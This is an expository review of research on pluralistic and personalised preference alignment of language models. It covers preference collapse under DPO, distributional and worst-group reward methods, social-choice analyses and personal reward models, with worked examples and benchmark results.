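All of GPO's published results are for multiple-choice questions. GPO by itself only predicts answers and doesn't change what the attached language model writes. Zhao, Dang and Grover describe how an operator could use the predictions to choose among responses. The language model would draft several, and the system would return the one the module estimates the group would like best. If the module compares every pair, eight drafts require 28 comparisons. The module could also serve as the reward model in reinforcement learning. The researchers tested neither option.

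Both would need members of the group to rate or compare long responses, which opinion surveys don't ask them to do. GPO's use of one averaged vector per text may also be a problem. An average can capture a question and a short option fairly well, but it could fail to distinguish two essays that reach opposite conclusions about the same subject.

The nearest test is *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), which trained Llama 3.2 3B to write for a person after seeing a few of that person's choices between responses. It used more than a million preferences that other language models generated for invented people. For invented people left out of training, a judge model chose the personalised responses over the original model's 82.6% of the time. A version based on GPO's objective, trained only to reproduce preferred responses, won 62.8% of its comparisons, about the same as putting the examples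 in the prompt without training (63.2%). That version isn't a test of GPO itself, because it fine-tunes the language model instead of attaching a module to it.

In a small study with 50 real people, participants preferred the personalised responses to the original model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned on varied viewpoints 72% of the time. The study used harmless questions of the kind people ask when seeking a recommendation, and the researchers deliberately left personalisation by values out of their main experiments.

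Two papers offer a little evidence closer to opinions. *Spectrum Tuning* includes held-out free-text tasks, some based on people's written opinions, and measures the probability a model assigns to the text people wrote. The Spectrum models did better than the base models in 4 of 33 comparisons, worse in 1 and about the same in the rest. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* found that recognition training on multiple-choice questions carried over to free text. The trained models were slightly easier to steer than the original base model (6.63 compared with 6.28), though fewer of their answers were valid. That experiment steered models between two opposite poles, which is much simpler than reproducing a real group's arguments.

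## What happens when preference training meets people who disagree?

To change what a language model writes, rather than only predict a group's answers, developers usually train the model on preference pairs. This works well when people broadly agree about which response is better. But members of the same group often disagree, and so do different groups whose choices are combined in one dataset. Ordinary preference training then tends to make the model give the majority's answer nearly every time.

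### How a 70% majority becomes near-unanimity

Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B. For every seven pairs in which A wins, the dataset has three in which B wins. The *reward margin* m is the quantity inside DPO's logistic function for a pair that A wins:

m = β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)]

For a pair that B wins, the margin is −m, so the average loss is

loss = −0.7 log σ(m) − 0.3 log σ(−m)

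The slope of this loss is σ(m) − 0.7, so the loss is lowest when σ(m) = 0.7, which gives m = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.85 means a 70% chance of being chosen, which is correct.

The problem comes from β, because training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(margin/β). With β at 0.1, a common setting, that factor is (7/3)¹⁰, or roughly 4,800. If the starting model was equally likely to write either answer, B's share falls from 50% to 0.02%.

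| β | Share of A when 70% prefer it | Share of A when 51% prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 60% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | 98% |

Setting β to 1 reproduces the split only because the starting model was equally likely to write A or B. If it had favoured B by nine to one, the trained model would write A only 21% of the time. These figures also assume that training reaches the minimum of the loss, and developers often stop before then.

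The same arithmetic applies to reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, because DPO solves the same problem. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case *preference collapse* and show that it can happen even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. They replace the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model with a bonus for spreading probability over many responses. The best solution then gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r), which in the example is 70% for A and 30% for B. Since most strings of tokens are gibberish, the practical version applies the bonus only to responses that resemble natural language.

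With this change, the divergence between the trained model and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Because divergence was measured against the reward model, the result doesn't show that the outputs matched people's actual preferences.

In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) measured how DPO affects minority preferences during training. They used two small models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, and tracked margins separately for pairs whose winning response expressed the most common view and pairs whose winning response expressed the least common one. Margins rose for the majority pairs, while those for the minority pairs were negative and kept falling.

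The derivation predicts this pattern. In the 70/30 example, the margin for a pair that B wins starts at zero and falls to −0.85. Any single score that correctly puts A ahead must give the minority's pairs a negative margin, so a negative margin isn't a fault in itself. The minority's answer nearly disappears because a small β turns a modest margin into very large odds against it.

### Disagreement as hidden context

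*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes disagreement as a case of *hidden context*, which is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is judging. It proves that a reward model trained on such data, given unlimited data and free to assign any score to each response, ranks responses by *Borda count*. This voting rule scores each response by the average probability that people prefer it to another one picked at random.

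Suppose 60% of people rank three responses P, Q, R and the other 40% rank them Q, R, P. P beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its count, the average of its win rates, is 0.60. Q beats P 40% of the time and R every time, so its count is 0.70. Q therefore gets the highest reward, although most people prefer P. If the dataset had left out R, P would have received the highest reward.

The result of preference training depends on which responses people compare. These usually come from a language model, which may produce many near-copies of one answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that applies voting theory to AI training, explains that adding near-copies can change the rewards of other responses. It also notes that Borda counts favour broadly acceptable responses over ones that some people love and others hate.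 The result also depends on how people label the data. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that reward learning does respect majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on their choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less often. This is slightly more convenient for most users but does serious harm to the few who need the information.

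Their remedy, *distributional preference learning*, gives each response a range of scores instead of one. In the simpler version, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and the probability that people prefer response a to response b is

Φ( (μₐ − μ_b) / √(sₐ² + s_b²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the formula gives 92%. If both standard deviations are 2, it gives 64%. The second version gives a probability to each of several fixed scores. A wide range of scores is a sign that something missing from the input, such as the judge's identity, affects how people rate the response.

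The researchers tested this on a dataset in which some people had been instructed to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The reward model's input didn't include which instruction applied to each pair. The researchers measured the share of the variation in scores explained by the responses' text. In the simpler version of the method, that share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected the conflict.

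They also scored responses by the bottom of their range instead of the average. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the second version then preferred the harmful response 13% of the time, down from 32% with the average. An ordinary reward model did so 25% of the time. The second version's accuracy in judging helpfulness stayed at 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

That test involved two sets of instructions, not two social groups. The method can show that people disagree about a response, but not who is on which side. Training a language model on the average score would still push it toward one answer. Using the bottom of the score range avoids responses that some people strongly dislike, but on a political question that could mean saying very little.

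### Predicting a belief before writing a response

Yao and colleagues' own method, *Group Distributional Preference Optimization* (GDPO), aims for distributional pluralism within one group. (Despite the similar name, it is a different method from GPO.) The model first predicts a *belief*, meaning how far it agrees with a position, and then writes a response that expresses that belief. The probability of a response y to a prompt x is

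p(y | x) = Σ p(b | x) p(y | b, x)

with the sum running over the possible beliefs b. The training loss has two parts.

- *Belief calibration* is KL(p(b | x), p\*) − log p(b | x). The first term brings the model's belief probabilities closer to p\*, the group's actual shares, and the second trains the model to write out the belief in words.
- *Belief-conditioned preference* is the ordinary DPO loss with the belief added to the input, so that π(y | x) becomes π(y | x, b).

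In the 70/30 example, the first part teaches the model to choose belief A 70% of the time. The second part teaches it to prefer answer A after belief A and answer B after belief B. The two kinds of pair no longer conflict because they have different inputs, and Yao and colleagues found that the margins for both rose together.

The tests of GDPO used dialogues that GPT-3.5 wrote from international survey questions, with 469 questions for the United States, 219 for Pakistan and 162 for South Africa. The survey answers served as beliefs, and each country had its own model. The table shows the Jensen-Shannon distance between each model's beliefs and its country's answers (lower is better).

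| Model and country | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, United States | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.188 |
| GPT-2 Large, Pakistan | 0.263 | 0.370 | 0.187 |
| GPT-2 Large, South Africa | 0.295 | 0.482 | 0.185 |
| Pythia-2.8B, United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pythia-2.8B, Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| Pythia-2.8B, South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

GDPO came closest to the target in every case. DPO did worse than the supervised fine-tuning that came before it, so it undid part of what the models had learned. GPT-4o, prompted with five examples, was further from the target than any of the trained models, at 0.528 to 0.552.

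GDPO reduces the distance mostly through belief calibration, which greatly reduced it when used alone, while the preference part alone did not. Calibration is close to what Suh and colleagues do with survey percentages, so GDPO's main addition is to connect those percentages to written responses.

The connection between the belief a model chooses and the response it then writes is still weak. GPT-4o judged that only 57% to 59% of the responses from Pythia trained with GDPO expressed the belief the model had just chosen, compared with 44% to 47% after supervised fine-tuning. Both of the trained models are small and old, and a stronger one would probably be more consistent.

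GDPO also came closest to the real spread of star ratings in a test on Amazon reviews of 692 films. In both tests, each response came with an explicit belief label. Most preference datasets lack these labels, and Yao and colleagues suggest inferring them with software that detects a text's stance.

### Several reward models and the worst-off group

Other methods start from disagreement between groups. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, first argue that a single reward model can't serve groups with different preferences. When the data pools everyone's choices, the best a single model can do is match the average, weighted by each group's share of the data. If φ stands for the weights of that reward model and φᵤ for the weights that would suit group u, they prove that

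‖φ − φᵤ‖ ≥ ε(1 − η) / (4D)

Here η is the group's share of the data, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D limits the size of the numbers that represent a response. If the group's preferences are distinctive, the mismatch can't be zero, and its lower limit rises as the group's share shrinks. A second proof shows that the language model must also fall short of the best model for that group.

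They call this an impossibility result, but it applies only to a reward model whose input doesn't identify whose preferences it is scoring. Adding a group's name to the input, as Kumar and colleagues do with subreddits, avoids the problem. The bound also depends only mildly on the group's share of the data. Shrinking the group from half of the data to a tenth raises 1 − η from 0.5 to 0.9, so the bound less than doubles.

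Chakraborty and colleagues measured a larger effect when they had GPT-4 play annotators from two groups with different tastes and trained one reward model on the two groups' pooled choices.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the fall had already happened at a ratio of two to one. At ten to one, the reward model did worse than chance for the minority, because it had learned the majority's preferences and applied them to people who often wanted the opposite.

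MaxMin-RLHF instead trains several reward models and discovers the groups from the data. The developer chooses the number of groups and then repeats two steps:

1. Assign each person to the reward model that makes that person's recorded choices most probable.
2. Retrain each reward model on the choices of the people assigned to it.

For example, suppose a person made three choices. The first reward model gives those choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.34. The second gives 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.14, so the procedure assigns the person to the first group. The procedure doesn't require demographic labels, but it does require data showing which choices came from the same person.

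The algorithm then uses reinforcement learning to train a single language model for all the groups. Before each update, it finds the group whose reward model currently gives the lowest expected score, and it trains the language model to raise that score.

In tests with Tulu2-7B, the clustering sorted all simulated annotators correctly after four rounds. GPT-4 then judged the trained models' responses against those of the original Tulu2-7B. On the first of three datasets, the MaxMin model won 57.5% of comparisons by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's. A model trained with a single reward model on a ten-to-one split won 55.1% and 45.1%.

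However, the MaxMin reward models appear to have learned from an even split, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward model trained on an even split, which won 56.0% and 52.0%. MaxMin was also ahead for both groups on the other two datasets, but by three points or less. With only 50 test prompts, chance can easily move a win rate by seven points. *MPO* (2025), which proposes an alternative that needs less compute, also criticises MaxMin as compute-intensive and unstable to train.

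### Average and worst-group aims

Whether to help the worst-off group or maximise the average is a choice about values. The two aims can lead to different responses, for example when group A makes up 80% of users and group B the other 20%.

| | Score for group A | Score for group B | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response X | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.1 |
| Response Y | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.5 |

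X wins on the average, and Y wins under the worst-group rule. Y would also win on the average if group A made up less than about 57% of users. The worst-group rule doesn't depend on group size, so Y would win even if group B were 1% of users, which many people would consider too great a sacrifice by the other 99%. Halpern and colleagues' survey also discusses *Nash welfare*, which multiplies people's scores together and so penalises very low ones. Adjusted for group size, Nash welfare is almost the same for both, at 0.580 for X and 0.579 for Y.

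The worst-group rule also needs scores that are comparable across groups, and pairwise choices don't provide them. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 0.6 to all of group B's scores would leave every predicted choice unchanged. But group B's scores would then be 0.7 for X and 1.1 for Y, making the lowest score across groups 0.7 for X and 0.6 for Y, and the rule would pick X instead of Y. A developer has to put the groups' scores on a common scale before deciding which group is worst off.

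### Worst-group training without a reward model

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies the worst-group aim directly to DPO. The method puts the group's label in the prompt and minimises the DPO loss of whichever group has the highest loss. To do this, it gives each group a weight that grows with its loss. In simplified form, the algorithm multiplies each weight by exp(step size × loss) and rescales the weights to sum to one. If two groups start at 0.5 with losses of 0.9 and 0.5, a step size of 1 changes their weights to 0.60 and 0.40. If the losses stay the same, the next step changes them to 0.69 and 0.31, so the model learns more from the first group's pairs.

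The label makes this quite different from MaxMin-RLHF, where the model has no information about who is asking and so has to find responses that work for all groups. With a label, the model can give each group a different response, and the weights set only how much of the training effort each group gets. This is steerable pluralism with extra protection for groups that are hard to learn.

Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. They used a variant of DPO with a squared loss, which is less prone to extreme probabilities. Adding group weights to this training lowered the loss and raised the accuracy for the worst-served country, and it narrowed the gaps between countries.

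In every pair, though, the winning response was a country's most common answer and the losing one was another option chosen at random, so the experiment doesn't show how the method handles minority opinions within a country. The researchers acknowledge that the method offers little benefit when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn, and that it can lower average performance. They describe a setting that trades the method's aim against average performance.

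Using losses avoids arbitrary scores, but a group's loss also depends on how much its members disagree. If they split 70/30 on every pair, the loss can't fall below 0.61, however good the model is, while a unanimous group's loss can approach zero. With real, conflicting choices, the algorithm could keep adding weight to a group because its members disagree, even if the model isn't serving it badly.

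### Do the clusters match real groups?

Simulated annotators are easy to sort because the researchers build the groups in. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) tried clustering 21 real people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. A single reward model picked the preferred summary 52.1% of the time, and separate models for two clusters scored 53.2% and 52.7%. They count this as an improvement, but all three figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing. Summaries may also be a poor test, because people mostly agree about them. In a part of the same dataset where several people judged each pair, an average of 84% sided with the majority.

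That last figure comes from *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025), which raises a more basic objection to looking for groups. If a dataset doesn't record who made each choice, infinitely many mixtures of preferences fit it equally well. Suppose half of the choices favour formal responses and half favour short ones. The data could come from one group that likes formal, short responses and another that likes casual, long ones, or from one that likes formal, long responses and another that likes casual, short ones.

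Recording who made each choice, as MaxMin-RLHF does, removes some of this ambiguity. The clusters would still group people by how they rate responses, which needn't match their age, party or nationality. The worst-off cluster could just be people who dislike long answers. Sorting people by demographics also has a weakness, because people with the same recorded traits can disagree sharply and their tastes can change with the subject.

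Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues therefore train a set of reward models without trying to recover groups. For every pair of responses, the weighted share of models that score one higher should match the share of people who prefer it, which they call *pairwise calibration*. They fit each new reward model to the errors the earlier ones left. Training a language model on each reward model then gives a set of language models, and sampling from them by weight produces varied answers.

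A small set of reward models is provably enough to reach a given accuracy, and on four datasets, two to four reward models matched people's choices better than any single reward model that always favors the majority. That is a weak baseline because it treats a 70/30 split as 100/0, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can represent 70/30 correctly, as the DPO example shows. The set adds several models that each represent a consistent position, but none represents a named group, so the method suits distributional pluralism better than training for a particular population.

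### What comparisons can reveal

Recent work on social choice, the theory of combining many people's preferences into one decision, shows that part of the problem is the data. Halpern and colleagues explain in a 2026 survey that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one that is evenly split between two strong opinions, because both produce a 50/50 result. With such data, no training method can reliably favour responses with broad appeal over divisive ones. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out which types of people the population contains, so it is very valuable to record who made each choice, even if each person makes only two.

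*Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that annotators may also choose differently because several responses are acceptable. The preference pairs in the 70/30 example would look the same whether everybody was happy with either answer or 30% of people could accept only B. When B disappears, the minority loses little in the first case but a great deal in the second.

Pooled training can even produce a reward model that scores one response higher when every voter prefers the other. This can happen because the same weights determine all the scores, so changing them to fit a common or heavily weighted kind of comparison can reverse the order of a pair that everyone agrees on. Earlier work had shown this for linear reward models, and Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that it can also happen with polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural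 networks.

Their proofs use datasets constructed to produce the failure and don't show how often it happens in practice. They also show that linear reward models avoid the failure in an idealised setting where the comparisons are spread evenly over all directions in which responses can differ. This suggests that choosing which responses people compare could help as much as using a more powerful model.

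A different rule for combining votes won't necessarily protect a minority either. *Nash learning from human feedback* drops the single score and looks for a model whose responses hold up best in pairwise votes against those of any other model. When majorities prefer P to Q, Q to R and R to P, the method spreads probability over all three. It also has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average welfare when each person makes one comparison. But when one response beats every other by majority vote, the trained model always gives that response, which is A in the 70/30 example, unless a penalty keeps it close to the starting model.

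*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that several of these links between alignment methods and voting theory aren't yet settled practice. One open issue is that under a Borda count, people can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences, for instance by ranking a strong rival last. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this incentive. Its main example is *random dictatorship*, which picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report matters only when it decides the outcome. If applied separately to each request in the 70/30 example, this rule would also give answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30%.

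## How are reward models fitted to individual people?

Suppose 51% of people prefer one answer to a question and 49% prefer another. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system that treats everyone alike must either always give the more popular answer, which disappoints 49% of people every time, or give each answer in proportion to its popularity, which disappoints everyone about half the time. A separate reward model for each person would avoid both problems, but few people will make the thousands of comparisons needed to train one. Most methods therefore use many people's choices to learn which qualities of a response matter, and then need only enough comparisons from each new person to estimate how much each quality matters to them.

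### A weighted sum of shared features

In its simplest form, person h's reward for response y to prompt x is

r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + w_dφ_d(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is a list of d numbers, called features, that describe the response. The features are the same for everyone, and only the weights w₁ to w_d vary from person to person. For example, if the two features are detail and directness, one person might have weights of 3 and 1, and another might have weights of 1 and 3.

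| Response | Detail | Directness | First person's reward | Second person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.8 |

Both people like both qualities, but they rank the responses in opposite orders. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first person has an 85% chance of choosing A over C, and the second has a 21% chance. A single model with their average weights, 2 for each quality, would score the responses 2.2, 2.0 and 2.0, so it would hardly distinguish between them.

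To fit the model to a new person, a developer keeps the features fixed and finds the weights that make the person's choices most probable. This is logistic regression, which a computer can solve reliably. Each comparison narrows the range of plausible weights. For example, A scores 0.8 higher than C on detail and 0.7 lower on directness, so choosing A suggests that 0.8w₁ is greater than 0.7w₂.

### Learning the features

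Barreto and colleagues replace the last layer of a language model with d outputs, one per feature, and train these outputs together with a list of weights for each rater, so nobody has to name the features in advance. The method needs only ordinary preference data and an anonymous number showing which rater made each choice.

*Low-rank reward modeling*, or LoRe, uses the same architecture. The name comes from picturing everyone's rewards as a table with a row for each person and a column for each response. A table for 1,000 people and 10,000 responses has 10 million entries, but with five features, 55,000 numbers can fill it in. The method assumes that a few features capture most of what people disagree about. The model misses some tastes if it has too few features, but with too many it can turn into a separate reward model for each rater, whose features don't help with new people.

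Barreto and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a model's average error in the training data can differ from its error across the whole population. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of raters, but if that number is fixed, it levels off above zero however many comparisons each rater makes. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each one comes from a different person. In practice, though, each rater has to supply several, because a single choice gives very little information about that rater's weights.

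The researchers tested the method on simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from a new user, the model predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. Retraining only the last layer of an ordinary reward model on the same ten comparisons brought no improvement, which suggests that training has to distinguish between raters from the start. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance when given the ten comparisons in their prompts.

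This test favours the method because the simulated users' preferences were weighted sums of features, as the method assumes. Few real people care about adverbs, so a language model's general knowledge of people was also little help. In a more realistic test, eight or ten existing reward models stood in for the users, and the method learned from 50 comparisons. It matched or beat the ordinary reward model in most cases, on examples where at least three of these simulated users disagreed with the majority.

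### Ideal points and hidden variables

A weighted sum implies that if some detail is good, more is always better. PAL, a method that Chen and colleagues published in 2024, can instead use *ideal points*. It represents each response and each person as a point in the same space, and the reward falls with the squared distance between them:

r_h(x, y) = −‖φ(x, y) − a_h‖²

Someone whose ideal level of detail is 0.5 would like response B best and find A and C equally far from ideal. No weight on detail alone could produce that ranking. The two approaches are still closely related, because when the formula compares two responses, the person's ideal point affects only a weighted sum of the differences between the responses' features. The rest of the formula is the same for everyone.

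PAL needs only a few parameters per person because it describes each person as a mixture of a few *prototypes* that everyone shares. A new person's comparisons only have to determine the proportions. The method assumes that everyone lies somewhere between the prototypes, so it can't fully represent a person whose tastes are more extreme than all of them.

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, drop the weighted sum altogether. In their method, VPL, an encoder network reads several of a person's comparisons and produces a probability distribution over a hidden variable z, a short list of numbers that summarises the person's tastes. The reward model then takes both the response and z as input. Training maximises

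E[ log P(choice | z) ] − KL( q(z | comparisons) ‖ p(z) )

The first term rewards values of z that explain the person's choices. The second penalises the encoder's distribution q for moving away from a general starting distribution p, which limits how much is inferred from a few choices. Because the encoder also estimates the uncertainty in z, the system can ask the person to compare the pairs of responses that would be most informative. Poddar and colleagues report that VPL predicted preferences 10% to 25% better than existing methods on language datasets.

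VPL can represent more complicated tastes than a weighted sum, but its reward model sometimes learns to ignore z and gives everyone the same rewards, which can't happen with a weighted sum. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure in some simulated control tasks. It also notes that VPL's encoder needs the same number of comparisons from every new user.

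### How varied the raters have to be

Shared features are useful only if the raters' choices reveal them. If every rater in the two-feature example cared equally about detail and directness, their comparisons would reveal only the sum of the two. The system could serve those raters well, but it couldn't fit a newcomer who likes detail and dislikes directness.

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) develops a theory of this requirement, in which users' weights must cover every direction in feature space where an error could change somebody's best response. Weights that span the whole space are enough, which with ten features requires ten users, none of whose weights is a combination of the others'. When the condition holds, the total error of a simple method that keeps refitting the features and weights stays bounded, however long it runs. When it fails, according to Kang, the total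 error of any method in a broad class grows at least logarithmically with time. In simulations with ten users and ten hidden features, the errors came mostly early in runs of 400,000 rounds.

Kang calls the condition both necessary and sufficient, but the claim of necessity looks weaker than it sounds. The theorems cover a fixed set of users, and if none of their choices can reveal a mistake about the features, that mistake doesn't change their rewards. The proofs also assume that each user's best response leads the next best by a fixed margin, so a very small error in the scores can't change which response comes first. Under these assumptions the condition seems to hold automatically, so the result about what happens when it fails would never apply. Variety among raters probably matters most for new users, whom the theorems don't cover.

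### Inspectable experts, stable traits and anonymous raters

Learned features are usually hard to interpret. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, studied reward models made of several "experts", each of which scores the response. A router sets each expert's weight based on the prompt. With ordinary training, the router spread its weight almost evenly and the experts behaved much alike. The researchers added penalties to make the router rely on few experts for any one prompt but use all of them across many prompts, and to keep the experts' scores from moving together.

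They tested this on Reddit discussions from four broad areas, such as cooking and fiction, without telling the model which area each came from. Of the prompts that most strongly activated an expert, 84.8% belonged to that expert's main area, compared with 60.8% under ordinary training. On a larger dataset, one expert specialised in competition mathematics and another in requests for harmful or sexually explicit material. The method slightly lowered general accuracy, from 72.9% to 70.2% on the Reddit data and from 84.8% to 83.8% on the larger dataset.

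The specialised experts were also easier to recombine. Wang and colleagues adjusted only the router, using 50 examples of a preference for one quality, such as creativity or scientific rigour. Accuracy rose from 46.3% to 72.1% with the specialised experts and from 43.9% to 53.5% with ordinary ones. However, these tests measured preferences for single qualities rather than the preferences of individual people. On a test in which each "user" was a different reward model, the improvement was only 2.5 percentage points.

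A person's choices also depend on the situation. In *EpiPersona*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) try to separate lasting traits from the circumstances of one conversation. For example, someone who wants short answers about work and someone who wants short answers about shopping may both care about efficiency. Their method turns each of a person's comparisons into a vector and replaces it with the nearest entry in a *codebook*, a limited set of vectors that all users share. This discards much of the detail about the topic. The reward model combines the person's entries with the current conversation. One version writes out the predicted preference for another model to use. Its accuracy fell by about 4 points when the conversation was unlike the person's earlier ones, compared with 14 and 18 points for two methods that summarise people in words.

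The third development deals with data that don't show who made each choice. For each pair of simulated behaviours, Kalra and colleagues subtract the rejected one's vector from the preferred one's. They get a set of shared features by applying principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to these differences. A new user's comparisons determine the weight of each feature for that user.

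This is consistent with the earlier result that many different mixtures of groups can explain anonymous choices equally well, because the method doesn't try to recover who the raters were. Principal component analysis treats a difference and its opposite almost alike, so the raters' choices have little effect on the directions it finds. The directions mostly show how the behaviours differ, and the method learns the new user's preferences from that user's own choices.

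Without raters' identities, the method predicted 72% to 94% of new users' choices across six simulated driving and robot tasks, compared with 50% to 76% for a single reward model. Kalra and colleagues didn't test it on language models.

### How well personal reward models predict choices

Results are much more modest for real people than for simulated users. Zhang and colleagues compared several methods on PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with language models, and on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two anonymous models' responses. None of the people in the test appeared in the training data. The table shows how often each method picked the response the person preferred, using Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

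| Method | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B | Arena, 3B | Arena, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 56.6% | 57.1% | 51.9% | 54.1% |
| GPO | 55.3% | 56.5% | 53.9% | 56.7% |
| LoRe | 53.6% | 51.7% | 53.2% | 52.5% |
| VPL | 58.3% | 58.2% | 56.7% | 54.9% |
| EpiPersona | 60.2% | 58.5% | 59.6% | 57.5% |

EpiPersona did best throughout, but it beat the ordinary reward model on PRISM by only 1.4 to 3.6 percentage points. The margins of error are up to 1.8 points on PRISM and 4 to 6 points on Arena, so most differences on Arena could be due to chance. LoRe did worse than the ordinary model on PRISM. Kang mentions that Rezk and colleagues (2025) similarly found that reward models without personalisation often match or beat personalised ones.

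*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) tries to isolate personal taste from general quality. It uses 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society from an existing dataset, which also lists what each person wanted from an answer. For example, one person who asked about a problem at work wanted the answer to cover how to communicate with a supervisor. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met the person's criteria and one that avoided them. Human raters scored how well the responses met the criteria on a five-point scale. Responses written to meet the criteria averaged 4.8 to 4.9, and those written to avoid them averaged about 1.5.

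| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |
| Ordinary reward model (Llama 8B) | 59.3% | 57.5% | 60.9% |
| GPO (Llama 8B) | 58.8% | 66.5% | 67.6% |
| VPL (Llama 8B) | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| PAL (Llama 8B) | 48.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, given the criteria | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

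The model had information about the person only in the last row. The other rows show how well a model does with only a general sense of quality, and the gap of more than 20 points shows how much knowing what somebody wants can help. The responses weren't perfectly matched in general quality. Raters gave the rejected responses 4.3 to 4.6 for helpfulness, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the preferred ones. A simple classifier that used only features of writing style, such as sentence length, picked the right response 61% to 65% of the time.

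Adding each person's earlier questions to the prompt lowered the accuracy of general reward models. Using a separate model trained to infer the person's criteria from those questions recovered the lost accuracy and often raised it above the level reached without any history. For VPL, the history raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points in two subjects and slightly lowered it in the third.

The benchmark is a poor test of VPL and PAL as designed. It has only one question per person, so Ma and colleagues had to replace the step that learns from a person's own comparisons. The benchmark measures whether a model can infer what someone wants from their past questions, not whether it can fit weights to their choices.

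### From a personal reward to a response

A reward model only scores responses, so a system needs some way to act on the scores. Each option has its own costs.

| Route | Extra cost for a new person | Cost of each response |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model for the person | A reinforcement-learning run and stored weights | One ordinary response |
| Train one model that takes the person's weights or z as input | None after the shared training | One ordinary response |
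| Reward-guided decoding | None | One response, plus many reward scores while writing it |
| Best of n samples | None | n responses and n reward scores |

Giving each of a million people a separate model would take a million training runs and 35 terabytes of storage, even with adapters as small as those for GPT-3. Poddar and colleagues instead train a single model on many values of z, so that a new person's z is enough to steer it. As with the worst-group rule, different people's rewards have to be comparable. If one person's rewards run from −10 to 10 and another's from −1 to 1, training will mostly favor the first person. VPL therefore rescales the rewards to a common range.

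*Reward-guided decoding* does not change the language model's weights. At each step, the system takes the most probable next tokens, scores each continuation with the personal reward model, and raises the probability of those that score well. With 20 candidates per step, a 300-token response requires 6,000 scores. The reward model also has to score unfinished text, although people usually compare complete responses.

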